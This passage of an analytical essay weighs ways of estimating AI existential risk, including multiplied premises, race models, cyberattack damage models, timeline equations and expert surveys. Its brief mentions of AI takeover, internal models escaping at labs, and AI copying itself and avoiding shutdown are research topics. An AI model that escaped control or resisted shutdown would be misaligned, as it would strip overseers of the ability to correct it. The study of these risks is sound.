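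Martin, Chrisman and Englander reproduced the effect in their own model. As they added uncertainty to Carlsmith's premises, the median result fell from 5% to about 0.75%, while the ordinary average barely moved. Being less sure of the premises doesn't change the actual risk, but they pointed out that the same uncertainty would make catastrophe look more likely if the model instead listed things that must go right for us to survive.

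Bates cared more about the spread of results than about any average, and argued that we probably live in a world where the risk is below 3%. But we can divide a risk into "worlds" in many ways. A 10% risk might be an even chance of 9.9% or 10.1%, or an even chance of 1% or 19%. The second division is useful to a funder if it corresponds to something she could find out, such as whether safe AI is easy to build. She can't learn what that something is from random combinations of survey answers.

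### Putting the steps in a race

Bates later changed the structure of the model instead of the average. In Carlsmith's argument, AI is like a lone runner in a hurdles race who may or may not reach the end. Bates added other runners. One is research on alignment, which means making AI reliably do what people intend, and the others are disasters such as nuclear war. AI can't get out of control if researchers solve alignment or a nuclear war kills everyone first.

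The survey asked for dates as well as probabilities. The median respondent expected an AI catastrophe, if there was one, between 2054 and 2057, and a solution to alignment in 2060. In a model that uses only these medians, the solution always arrives a few years too late. But about a fifth of the respondents expected alignment to be solved before the date they gave for a catastrophe. When Bates ran thousands of simulations with dates drawn from the survey, the estimated risk of a catastrophe from out-of-control AI fell from 9.8% to 6.7%.

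For example, suppose the catastrophe would come in 2050 or 2060, and the solution in 2055 or 2065, with each date equally likely and independent of the others. On average, the catastrophe would come first. But in one case out of four, the solution would come in 2055, in time to prevent a catastrophe in 2060, so the risk falls by a quarter.

This reduction is more meaningful than the fall to 1.6%. Bates kept the probability of each step at its ordinary average, so the change came from a possible real-world event, that people might solve the problem in time. However, some of the reduction came from other disasters happening first, which is not reassuring. The model also treats alignment as a single discovery that removes all of the danger. If early AI brings both the catastrophe and the solution forward, drawing their dates independently will make the solution come first too often.

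Bates tried another version in which an early test for unsafe AI could also prevent the catastrophe, and the risk fell substantially again. None of these changes required new evidence about AI. People who accept the same survey answers can still reach risk estimates several percentage points apart because they disagree about which events belong in the model.

### What other industries do with risk models

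Engineers have multiplied chains of probabilities for decades. Suppose a nuclear plant has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of a broken cooling pipe. If the emergency pumps then fail one time in 100, and the containment building then fails one time in ten, the chance of a major release is one in a million per year. Carlsmith's calculation is of the same kind, but engineers can estimate their probabilities by testing pumps and counting broken pipes.

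Analysts still have to consider whether the failures share a cause. If earthquakes cause all the broken pipes, and an earthquake that strong disables the pumps half the time, the chance of a release is 1 in 20,000, which is 50 times as high as it would be if the failures were independent. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) says that published attempts to quantify AI risk tend to overlook such connections. In one of its examples, a model treats attempts to break into a computer system as independent events. Attackers learn from failed attempts, so the model underestimates their chance of eventually succeeding.

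Touzet and her colleagues divide risk modelling into two tasks: building scenarios that trace each step from a source of danger to the harm, and estimating how likely and how severe each scenario is. They complain that work on AI usually does only one. For example, companies measure what their systems can do, but a dangerous ability isn't yet a harm, and the measurements don't show who would use it or against whom.

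The paper draws two lessons from nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarines. The first is that regulators often make companies model their risks, usually according to international standards. The second is that all five industries combine probabilities with fixed requirements that apply however unlikely the danger is. For example, an airliner must be able to climb safely if an engine fails at the worst moment of take-off.

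The American navy's submarine safety programme goes furthest, refusing to accept calculated probabilities as grounds for certifying a submarine because nobody can verify them. Inspectors want facts that someone has observed, measured or tested, such as the strength of the hull at a given depth. A critic who took this view of AI would reject even a calculated estimate such as Carlsmith's 5%, so a model in the strong sense wouldn't satisfy them.

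Touzet and her colleagues want fixed requirements for AI too. They argue that some AI disasters would be so severe that the only acceptable probability is zero, and they call for research into systems that developers can prove safe. Developers currently train AI systems instead of designing each part, and they can't fully explain how the systems work. Even a correct proof would depend on assumptions about the world outside the computer, so the all-things-considered probability would stay above zero. But a proof could remove some of the guesses that Carlsmith had to make.

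### The cost of AI-assisted cyberattacks

Cybercrime is a better subject for calculation than human extinction because it happens every day. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, built models of nine kinds of attack. A companion paper, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), describes the general method. Each model combines four quantities:

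expected damage per year = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

Suppose 50 criminal groups each attempt four attacks a year, 5% of the attacks succeed, and each success costs the victim $2 million. The expected damage is $20 million a year. Now suppose AI raises the number of groups to 60, the attacks per group to five, the success rate to 8%, and the cost per success to $2.5 million. The expected damage triples to $60 million a year, although none of the four quantities has grown by more than 60%.

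Murray and colleagues estimated the damage without AI from records of past attacks, case studies and expert review. To estimate how much AI would change each quantity, they took tasks from two tests of hacking ability and asked how much an AI that could do a given task would help an attacker. Nine security experts answered for one of the nine risk models, discussed their disagreements and answered again. For a larger set of estimates, the researchers used language models to simulate experts, and one human expert checked the results for implausible numbers.

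A final simulation drew from everyone's ranges to produce a distribution of yearly damage. In seven of the nine models, the AI systems available at the time increased the expected damage. An AI that could do every task in both tests would increase it much further. All four quantities contributed to the increase. Neither skilled nor unskilled attackers consistently benefited more from AI.

The link between a test score and a real attack is the weak point, because it comes from opinion. The human experts disagreed most about quantities with no upper limit, such as the number of attackers, and about what would follow if AI could do the hardest tasks. For these quantities, the language models predicted smaller increases than the experts did, and with more certainty. That certainty might reflect better knowledge, but it could also be overconfidence, and the study had no real outcomes to compare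 the predictions with.

Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers to make decisions. They published the numbers so that experts could find precisely where they disagree. This aim is modest but realistic, because experts can use later records of attacks to check whether an estimate was too high. There are few such chances to correct Carlsmith's premises before it is too late.

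### Models of when AI will take over programming

Other models forecast when AI will reach some level of ability. The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, bases much of its forecast on AI's time horizon, the measure of task length that Cotra also tried to predict. In a simplified version, the forecaster needs three inputs. H is the time horizon today, R is the one AI would need to replace human programmers, and d is the time that the horizon takes to double. Then

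time until AI replaces programmers = d × log₂(R/H)

If AI can now do tasks that take a person two hours, its time horizon has to double about ten times to reach tasks that take a person a year, or about 2,000 working hours. At four months per doubling, that takes about three years and four months.

We can measure H and estimate d from past data, but R is a judgment about what programmers do. In 2026, according to the AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo lowered his median estimate of R from three years to one because a new model, Claude Opus 4.6, had impressed him. In the simplified version, this brings the date forward by d × log₂(3), or about six months if the horizon doubles every four months. The equation determines the size of that shift, but it doesn't show whether lowering R was justified.

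The assumption that d stays constant matters even more, and it was central to a dispute over the original 2025 model. In one version of that model, each doubling took 10% less time than the one before. If the first takes 4.5 months, the total time for endlessly many doublings is

4.5 + 4.05 + 3.645 + … = 4.5/(1 − 0.9) = 45 months

On this curve, AI can do tasks of any length within 45 months, whether its time horizon today is an hour or a second. In June 2025 a physicist who writes as titotal published a long critique of the model. Titotal objected, among other things, that there was too little evidence for the curve and that simulations built on it made a guess look like rigorous research.

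The modelers accepted some of the corrections but defended building such models. They argued that forecasters who rely on intuition also make assumptions about how fast progress will speed up, and that nobody can check those assumptions unless the forecaster writes them down. The critique is evidence for this, since titotal could find the problem only because the modelers had published their calculation.

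But most people who read a forecast don't read its code. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that Vice President JD Vance read *AI 2027*. Touzet and colleagues favour calculation but warn that people give too much weight to numbers that look precise. A calculation can therefore help specialists correct one another while misleading everyone else. Authors can make it less misleading by publishing how much the answer changes when they replace the most doubtful assumption. Here, that would mean showing the date with a constant doubling time next to the date with a shrinking one.

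The group has since used modelling to judge a company's decision. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, announced that Anthropic, the AI company he runs, had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. He called this "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) calls the announcement a step in the right direction that doesn't go far enough. The group's forecasters estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days.

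A six-week delay at Anthropic can postpone dangerous capabilities by only a few days because other companies might develop them too. Suppose Anthropic would have been first in a third of cases, and in those cases a rival would have followed nine days later on average. Even if the delay always made Anthropic lose its lead, dangerous capabilities would arrive only three days later on average. They would be postponed for longer if rivals were further behind or slowed down too.

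It can be reasonable to estimate a delay in days when nobody knows the date to within a year, because a difference can be easier to estimate than a date. If forecasters run a simulation twice with the same inputs, once with the delay and once without, a mistake about the general pace of progress affects both runs and largely cancels out. Mistakes about Anthropic's lead or its rivals' reactions don't cancel, because they change the delay's effect. Since two to three days is a median, the postponement could still be much longer in a minority of cases, such as those where Anthropic would otherwise have been months ahead.

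## AI risk estimates given without a calculated model, and their use in policy

Most AI risk estimates that reach the public rest on judgment rather than a calculated model. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and wrote that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's alignment science research, replied that Coxon was right and that he personally put the chance of AI killing all humans within ten years at more than 10%. Coxon's post had over 110 million views within days, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026).

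Hubinger volunteered the figure rather than giving it in a survey. NDTV's *Can AI Kill All Humans Within Next Decade?* quotes it as ">10 per cent", which is a lower limit, so he may think the chance is 11% or 50%. GDN Online adds that he called the risk from existing models low and didn't say how later ones might wipe people out.

A survey from February 2026 gave a higher estimate, but for a different event. Before the Summit on Existential Security, the organisers asked attendees to estimate the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100. Among the 59 people who agreed to share their answers, the median was 25%, the average was 34%, and the range was 5% to 95%.

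The question behind the 25% median didn't mention AI, so the figure shouldn't be read as an estimate of AI risk. One respondent was thinking mainly of effects such as nuclear war after a collapse of civilisation. Respondents also understood "disempowerment" differently. One wouldn't count a future in which human preferences still had a major influence as disempowerment, even if today's humans were gone. Another put extinction alone below 10%. People who think the danger is small also have little reason to attend such a meeting, so the median is weak evidence of what AI researchers in general believe.

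The table adds two more personal estimates that Axios lists, and the medians from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022.

| Who gave the estimate | Event | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Summit attendees | Extinction or permanent disempowerment by 2100, from any cause | Median 25% |
| Evan Hubinger | AI kills all humans within ten years | More than 10% |
| Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI | AI causes human extinction | 10% to 20% |
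| Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic | Things go "really, really badly" | 25% |
| AI experts in the tournament | AI causes human extinction by 2100 | Median 3% |
| Superforecasters in the tournament | AI causes human extinction by 2100 | Median 0.38% |

Hubinger's figure looks milder than the summit's, but it covers a much shorter period. If the risk stayed at 10% per decade until 2100, it would add up to about 55%. The total would be lower if Hubinger thinks most of the danger falls in the next few years, but readers can't tell from the figure whether that is his view.

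Axios suggests that people inside an AI company can use "10%" as shorthand for enormous uncertainty, while outsiders hear it as they would hear Boeing's head of safety announce a one-in-ten chance of disaster before take-off. Gold (2026), in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, objects that people assume a number from someone with Hubinger's job is an expert estimate, although nobody has observed an extinction caused by AI and no field has a record of predicting one. Gold's warning against giving the number too much authority is fair, but Hubinger may still have relevant knowledge because he studies how AI systems go wrong.

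### The case against using the estimates in policy

Narayanan and Kapoor made a fuller version of this objection in their 2024 essay *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. If they predicted an 80% chance that aliens would land within ten years, they write, you would ask for their evidence. A tipster doesn't owe you an explanation for a horse-racing tip, because you can ignore it, but you can't ignore a law. They hold that a government shouldn't restrict people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. They also hold that officials who act on a forecast must be able to explain it to the people the policy would burden, such as developers who would have to stop releasing AI models openly. They don't object to forecasts made for research or private decisions.

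In their view, a forecaster can try to convince a sceptic by induction from past cases, deduction from a theory, or appeal to her own judgment.

A forecaster using induction needs a reference class, which is a set of similar past cases. An insurer can use past accidents among similar drivers, and choosing a different set of drivers might change the estimate by 20%. Political events are harder to classify. Tetlock has said that a Greek exit from the euro could count as a failed negotiation, a withdrawal from an international agreement, or a forced currency conversion. For extinction by AI, people have proposed using the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution, and accidents that caused mass deaths. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that we can't learn from any of these whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it. They are applying the strong definition of a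 model, because they want records from which a forecaster could calculate a number.

Narayanan and Kapoor apply the same standard when they look for a theory that could support an estimate. Sherlock Holmes can put the chance of catching a suspect at exactly two thirds because he has worked out that the man is searching a known set of plaster busts for a jewel. Scientists can similarly extrapolate the frequency of large asteroid impacts from thousands of small ones they have observed, and they use physics and data from nuclear tests to estimate how big an impact would darken the sky and ruin the world's harvests. For AI, some researchers have estimated how much computing power a human-level system would need by comparing it with the brain. Narayanan and Kapoor find those assumptions far weaker than the ones about asteroids, and point out that such estimates don't address loss of control. Their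 standard is close to Stark's, since Carlsmith's multiplication would probably not satisfy them either without a tested theory to supply its inputs.

That leaves judgment as the basis for the estimates. In the tournament, the middle half of the AI experts put the probability of extinction by AI between 0.25% and 12%, and the middle half of the superforecasters put it between almost zero and 1%. Their written explanations contained no quantitative models of how AI might cause extinction. Participants imagined an AI persuading people to give it control of critical systems, or cooling the planet because computers run better in the cold. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that the forecasters had no special "knowledge, evidence, or models" to make their hunches more credible than anyone else's.

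This step depends on the weak definition, and it is harder to prove than the other two. A missing data set is easy to notice, but to show that forecasters know nothing special, Narayanan and Kapoor would have to show that years of training AI systems or studying past disasters leave a person no better informed than someone without that experience. They show only that informed people's estimates differ by a factor of 100 or more.

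### Whether a track record could help

A forecaster who can't explain her number might still earn trust by having been right before. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that this fails for rare events, and support the claim with a calculation. Imagine two forecasters who face events whose true chances are spread evenly between 0 and 1. One always gives the true chance. The other does the same but never goes below 1%. When the true chance p is below 1%, the second forecaster's Brier score is worse by (0.01 − p)² on average. Only one event in a hundred is that unlikely, so over all events her average score is worse by

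0.01³/3 ≈ 0.0000003

Luck affects scores far more than this. They estimate that the better forecaster would need about a trillion forecasts to have a 95% chance of outscoring the other.

Narayanan and Kapoor's figure of a trillion questions is so large partly because their two forecasters answer different questions, so luck on every question adds noise to the comparison. If both answer the same questions, their scores differ only on events below 1%. About 80,000 questions would then be enough, and only about 800 of them would affect the comparison. Consistent overestimation is even easier to detect. If a forecaster gives 1% to each of 300 unrelated events and none of them happens, her estimates were probably too high, because this would happen only 5% of the time if 1% were right. Such errors are therefore detectable in principle, contrary to what Narayanan and Kapoor claim. But nobody has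 300 unrelated dangers that resemble AI, and a good record on elections wouldn't make us believe a forecaster about something as different as an alien landing.

They also suspect that the estimates are too high. People who think AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and the forecasting community overlaps with effective altruism, a movement that has long worried about AI. A biased election forecaster would find out after a few elections, but forecasters have no comparable way to correct a bias about extinction. Averaging many forecasts doesn't help if most of the forecasters share the same bias.

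Another of their reasons, based on scoring rules, is weaker. They expect unsure forecasters to report the high end of their range, because one common scoring rule gives an infinite penalty for assigning 0% to an event that happens. In a footnote, they say more exactly that scoring rules reward reporting the average of the range. Someone who thinks the chance is equally likely to be 0.1% or 10% should then report about 5%. The average is the right number to act on, so reporting it doesn't exaggerate the risk.

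Narayanan and Kapoor leave out reasons why forecasters might guess too low. They say the burden of proof falls on those who want to restrict freedom. This principle is about who should have to justify a law, and it isn't evidence of how likely an AI disaster is.

### From an estimate to a decision

They worry most about people multiplying a guessed probability by an enormous loss. A 1% chance of killing eight billion people amounts to 80 million expected deaths, which would seem to justify almost any law. If we also count everyone who might be born in the future, even a tiny probability would put extinction ahead of every other problem. They compare this reasoning to Pascal's wager, the argument that you should believe in God because even a tiny chance of eternal hell outweighs any earthly sacrifice.

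In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, the mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026) explains why he agreed to advise a new institute where mathematicians will work on AI safety. While admitting to great uncertainty, he calculates that if they can reduce the probability of extinction by 0.1 percentage points, the expected number of lives saved is over eight million. The calculation uses only the reduction in risk, but the reduction can't be larger than the total risk, so the total must be at least 0.1%. If it were one in a million, eliminating it would save only about 8,000 lives in expectation. Gowers also needs a reason to think that mathematicians could reduce the risk by 0.1 percentage points, which is a separate judgment.

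A reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay raised the related problem that an official judging a policy needs to know the risk both with and without it. If we were certain to divert any dangerous asteroid, the chance of an impact would be close to zero, but that would be no reason to cancel the diversion programme. A law that cuts the risk from 10% to 9% does about as much good as one that cuts it from 1% to 0.1%, although the starting risks differ tenfold. With AI, the risk without a policy is hard even to define, because companies also work on controlling their systems in order to sell them.

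Narayanan and Kapoor advise governments to adopt policies that would be worthwhile even if the risk were negligible, and to reject restrictions on AI development, which they think are likely to increase the risk. Another reader replied that the uncertainty applies to their view too. If nobody can estimate the risk, it is hard to see how Narayanan and Kapoor can be confident that restrictions would raise it. Their claim about restrictions is also a judgmental forecast. They promised to defend it in a later essay, but it has to meet the standard they set for everyone else's forecasts before governments act on it.

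### What the defenders of such estimates reply

Narayanan and Kapoor say they largely agree with Alexander that one-off events can have probabilities, but they object that AI risk estimates are unreliable. Alexander argues that ignorance would give 50%, so any lower number already rests on knowledge. This answers only part of their objection, because they can accept it and still say that the knowledge is too limited to justify a law.

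Alexander's essay *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities* also makes an argument more directly relevant to policy. Some people get angry when an opponent answers their reasoning by mentioning that Yoshua Bengio, one of the most cited researchers in AI, gives a 20% chance of catastrophe. Alexander compares citing Bengio to mentioning that climatologists believe in global warming. Citing the number points readers to a knowledgeable person's arguments, which they should go and read, though the number isn't itself an argument. Alexander grants that probabilities about AI are "more lightly held" than those about Mars or impeachment. The comparison is generous, though, because climatologists mostly agree with one another. When experts disagree as much as they did in the tournament, an official can find one to support almost any policy.

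An employee of the forecasting site Metaculus replied to Narayanan and Kapoor on the Effective Altruism Forum, defending numerical estimates as a way to see what would change people's minds. In the employee's example, one person puts the risk at one in a million and another at 10%. Both would worry more if a huge AI-assisted cyberattack shut down the American power grid for a day. The sceptic gives such an attack a 1% chance and would raise the risk estimate to one in a thousand if it happened. The worried person gives it an 80% chance and would raise the estimate only to 10.2%.

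The sceptic's numbers turn out to be inconsistent. A 1% chance of an attack, followed by a one in a thousand chance of extinction, already makes

0.01 × 0.001 = 0.00001

or one in 100,000, ten times the sceptic's total. The mistake helps the case for numbers more than it hurts it. If the sceptic had said "extremely unlikely, but I'd worry more after a big attack", nobody could have found the contradiction. Correcting it still wouldn't show whether the right answer was closer to one in 100,000 or to 10%.

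The reply also cites Metaculus users' combined forecast of a Russian invasion of Ukraine, which was 34% in mid-December 2021, 45% on 28 January 2022 and 70% on 11 February. Russia invaded on 24 February. Before the invasion, *Foreign Policy* published an article saying that Moscow probably wouldn't attack, and Al Jazeera published one saying that it wouldn't. The forecast would have been useful to an official, though nobody had calculated it from a theory of war. But Narayanan and Kapoor accept forecasting in geopolitics, and they could say that Russia had invaded its neighbours before and that the forecasters found out within three months whether they were right.

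Neither side says how good a justification has to be before a government may act on it. Officials often rely on judgment in decisions about wars or terrorist threats, so a calculated model can't be a general requirement. Some decisions may only require comparing a probability with a limit. *AI and the Future of National Security*, a survey by the Institute for Security and Technology, reports that 40% of respondents saw at least a 5% chance of AI causing a catastrophe with ten million or more deaths. According to the institute's *Safety Takes a Back Seat*, 61% put the probability at or above their own limit for continuing to push for American leadership in AI. Respondents can make that comparison without settling on an exact probability. But someone who rejects all such estimates would also want to know where the limit came from.

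### Tyler Cowen asks for a model

In March 2023, the economist Tyler Cowen argued in a blog post, *Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history*, that nobody had foreseen what printing or fossil fuels would do and that nobody can foresee what AI will do either. He thought that people who argue about AI for long enough become pessimistic because destruction is easier to describe than the many ways a society holds together. He called existential risk from AI a distant possibility, like every other particular future, and said we should "take the plunge".

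Alexander replied within days in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, on Astral Codex Ten. The fallacy is to infer "it will be fine" from "we have no idea what will happen". Alexander imagines astronomers spotting an alien starship a hundred miles long on its way to Earth. We would have no idea what it might do, and that uncertainty would be a reason to worry.

Alexander then looks for a better version of Cowen's argument. Cowen may mean that things very rarely kill off humanity, but the base rate depends on the reference class. Alexander counts about a hundred major inventions since the beginning of agriculture, none of which killed everyone, and about a dozen cases in which a more intelligent human species replaced its predecessor. Laplace's rule would give a risk of 1/102, or about 1%, from the first record and 13/14, or about 93%, from the second. Cowen may instead mean that extinction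 is only one of many possible futures, but by that reasoning anyone could lower the estimated risk from the starship by thinking of more harmless reasons for its visit.

The charge of a fallacy is a little unfair, because Cowen didn't argue from ignorance alone. He pointed out that it was good, on balance, that people went ahead with fire, and he evidently expects AI to resemble earlier technologies. That expectation is a reasonable model in the weak sense, but it is also a view about how AI is likely to turn out, which Cowen says nobody can have. Alexander, who gave a 33% chance of human extinction from AI, was at least open about holding such a view.

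Cowen's other complaint was that AI risk has no model in the strong sense. *Tyler Cowen's challenge to develop an 'actual mathematical model' for AI X-Risk* quotes an interview in which he said he had asked many well-informed people for an "actual mathematical model" of how the world is supposed to end. For COVID and climate change, he said, anyone can look at many models, decide whether they like them, and see them tested against data, but for AI "there isn't a single model done."

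Taken literally, this claim was false, because Carlsmith had multiplied his six probabilities two years earlier. But Cowen's comparison with climate models suggests he wanted more than named inputs and a rule for combining them. Climate scientists can run a model from 1900 and check whether it reproduces the warming since then, but nobody can check Carlsmith's premises that way. The same post links to a prediction market on whether Cowen would agree by October 2023 that someone had developed a model. The market had to rely on Cowen's opinion because he hadn't specified what a model would need to pass.

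Richard Ngo, who then worked on governance at OpenAI, doubted that a formal model would "shed much light". In a comment that Marginal Revolution (2023), Cowen's blog, reprinted in April, he conceded that researchers worried about AI had written too few formal papers, and he knew of only one peer-reviewed paper that made their case. He wanted to establish the danger as a credible hypothesis, and thought that most people who found it credible would agree to investigate further. This justifies research, which sacrifices little compared with the possible loss. Stopping AI development would sacrifice far more, and credibility alone may not be enough to justify it.

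Another reader asked whether Cowen would demand equations before listening to experts on the chance of a war with China. If not, he would need to explain why AI requires a stricter standard.

### Eleven sceptics and eleven worried experts

If people give different estimates because they have different information, sharing it should bring their estimates closer together. The Forecasting Research Institute tested this in April and May 2023 with 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 concerned experts, whom it found through Open Philanthropy and the effective altruism community. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, reports that the participants spent eight weeks reading, making forecasts and arguing online and in video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant 31.

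The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The researchers defined this as extinction, or a collapse in which either the population stayed below one million or the world economy stayed below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years. An AI takeover that left billions of people alive and reasonably prosperous wouldn't meet this definition, though it would count as disempowerment in the summit survey.

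The sceptics' median was 0.10% at the start and 0.12% at the end. The concerned group's median fell from 25% to 20%. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates said they did so because the public and policymakers had started taking notice after the release of GPT-4, so persuasion by the sceptics was not the main reason for the fall. Both groups could summarise the other side's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain the gap between their estimates.

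The two groups also largely agreed about whether powerful AI is coming. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would outperform people at more than 95% of economically relevant kinds of thinking, and the median concerned participant gave 88%. They disagreed about what would follow, and much of that disagreement was about timing. The concerned group's median estimate of when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. The concerned group gave a 40% chance of a very bad outcome from AI within the next thousand years, such as extinction or the loss of half the population, and the sceptics gave 30%.

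The two groups also started from different pictures of the world. The sceptics assumed that big changes usually happen slowly. The concerned group thought of the large animals that died out on most continents after humans arrived. Each picture is a model in the weak sense, and each resembles one of the reference classes in Alexander's argument with Cowen. The concerned group was also more willing to trust theoretical arguments with several steps. One commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary thought the group had to rely on such arguments, because someone who predicts a break with the past has to explain why it will happen. Another replied that long arguments about the future are usually wrong, even when there is a good reason to make them.

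The researchers asked participants to look for cruxes, meaning questions that would be answered by 2030 and would change people's minds. Suppose a concerned participant starts at 25% and thinks there is a 20% chance of good news that would lower her estimate to 6.2%. Without that news, she would go up to 29.7%, since

0.2 × 6.2% + 0.8 × 29.7% ≈ 25%

By the researchers' measure, a question like that gives only 5% to 10% as much information as learning whether the catastrophe will happen. One of the best real cruxes was whether METR or a similar group would find by 2030 that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The researchers expected the answer to reduce the gap between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5.

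The sceptics said that real demonstrations of dangerous behaviour would persuade them more than theory would. Some evidence of that kind has since appeared. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter* covered the escape of internal models at OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2026. Asking the same 11 people again would test whether such evidence changes their estimates as they predicted.

The researchers picked people who already disagreed strongly, so the gap between the groups doesn't measure how much experts disagree in general. The gap may also matter less for policy than it seems. One sceptic wrote that a 1% risk is high. A participant thought that a 1% chance of losing 60% of humanity called for the same response as a 25% chance, because both were far too high. Narayanan and Kapoor would reject the 1% estimate too, so for them agreement about the response wouldn't settle what policy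 should be.

### Belief and plausibility instead of one number

A single probability can hide how much a forecaster knows, so she could report her ignorance separately. Lohn proposes doing this with Dempster-Shafer theory, which dates from the 1960s and 1970s. In his example, you have seen three sides of a six-sided die, one with a star and two blank, and you want to know the chances of rolling a star.

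You have seen three of the six sides, one with a star and two blank. You know of one star among six sides, so the evidence supports a star to degree 1/6, or 17%, which Lohn calls the belief. At most four sides can have stars, so the plausibility of a star is 4/6, or 67%. The gap between the two reflects your ignorance about the three sides you haven't seen. If you assume that they resemble the sides you have seen, the probability of a star is 1/3.

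Other assumptions are reasonable too. Laplace's rule gives each unseen side a 2/5 chance of having a star, which makes the chance of rolling one 1/6 + 3/6 × 2/5, or about 37%. If you treat each unseen side as equally likely to have a star or not, the chance is about 42%. The belief and the plausibility stay at 17% and 67% under either assumption, because they depend only on what you have seen.

To apply this to AI, Lohn divides an expert's opinion into certainty that a catastrophe will happen (C), certainty that it won't (N), and ignorance (I), which add up to one. Then

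belief = C

plausibility = C + I = 1 − N

probability = C/(C + N)

Take someone who says that AI has a 10% chance of causing extinction. Her C must be one ninth of her N, but that leaves her ignorance open:

| Ignorance | Belief | Plausibility | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 80% | 2% | 82% | 10% |
| 99% | 0.1% | 99.1% | 10% |

Lohn shows that people who give very different probabilities of a catastrophe could still agree about the evidence for it. The sceptics' 0.1% and the concerned group's 25% are both compatible with a belief of 0.05%, if the sceptics' ignorance is 50% and the concerned group's is 99.8%. They would then disagree only about how strong the evidence against a catastrophe is. Lohn doesn't think the groups meant this, since the concerned group did find some arguments for catastrophe convincing, but nobody had asked them whether they did.

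The method is hard to use for decisions. Suppose a precaution is justified if the chance of extinction is above 5%. The expert with 80% ignorance has a belief of 2% and a plausibility of 82%, which fall on opposite sides of that threshold. A government that waits for belief to pass 5% may act too late, but if it acts on plausibility, it would take precautions against almost anything it doesn't understand. It can use the 10% instead, but that is the number Lohn wanted to supplement.

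Combining experts is harder still. Lohn considers two who are 15% and 20% certain of catastrophe. If the rest of each opinion is ignorance, the combined belief is 1 − 0.85 × 0.80 = 32%, and the plausibility is 100%. If instead each is certain of the rest, so that the first has 85% certainty of survival and the second 80%, a common formula called Dempster's rule gives

(0.15 × 0.20)/(0.15 × 0.20 + 0.85 × 0.80) ≈ 4.2%

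for both belief and plausibility. The result is lower than either expert's number because the rule treats anything below 50% as evidence against a catastrophe. If both experts had started at 10% before looking at separate evidence, then 15% and 20% would both be bad news, and Bayes' theorem would give 28%. A rival rule that treats conflict between experts as ignorance gives a belief of 3% and a plausibility of 32%. Both rules also assume independent evidence, which is unlikely for two people who have read the same papers.

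Lohn admits that these differences are an important shortcoming. He also concedes that experts may be worse at estimating belief and plausibility than probability, because they have had less practice, and that all three are attempts to "quantify the unknowable". He advises policymakers to keep asking for a probability, but also to ask how strong the evidence is that the disaster will happen and how strong the evidence is that it won't. Hubinger could answer both questions in words, and an official could then check the evidence without deciding whether to believe the 10%.
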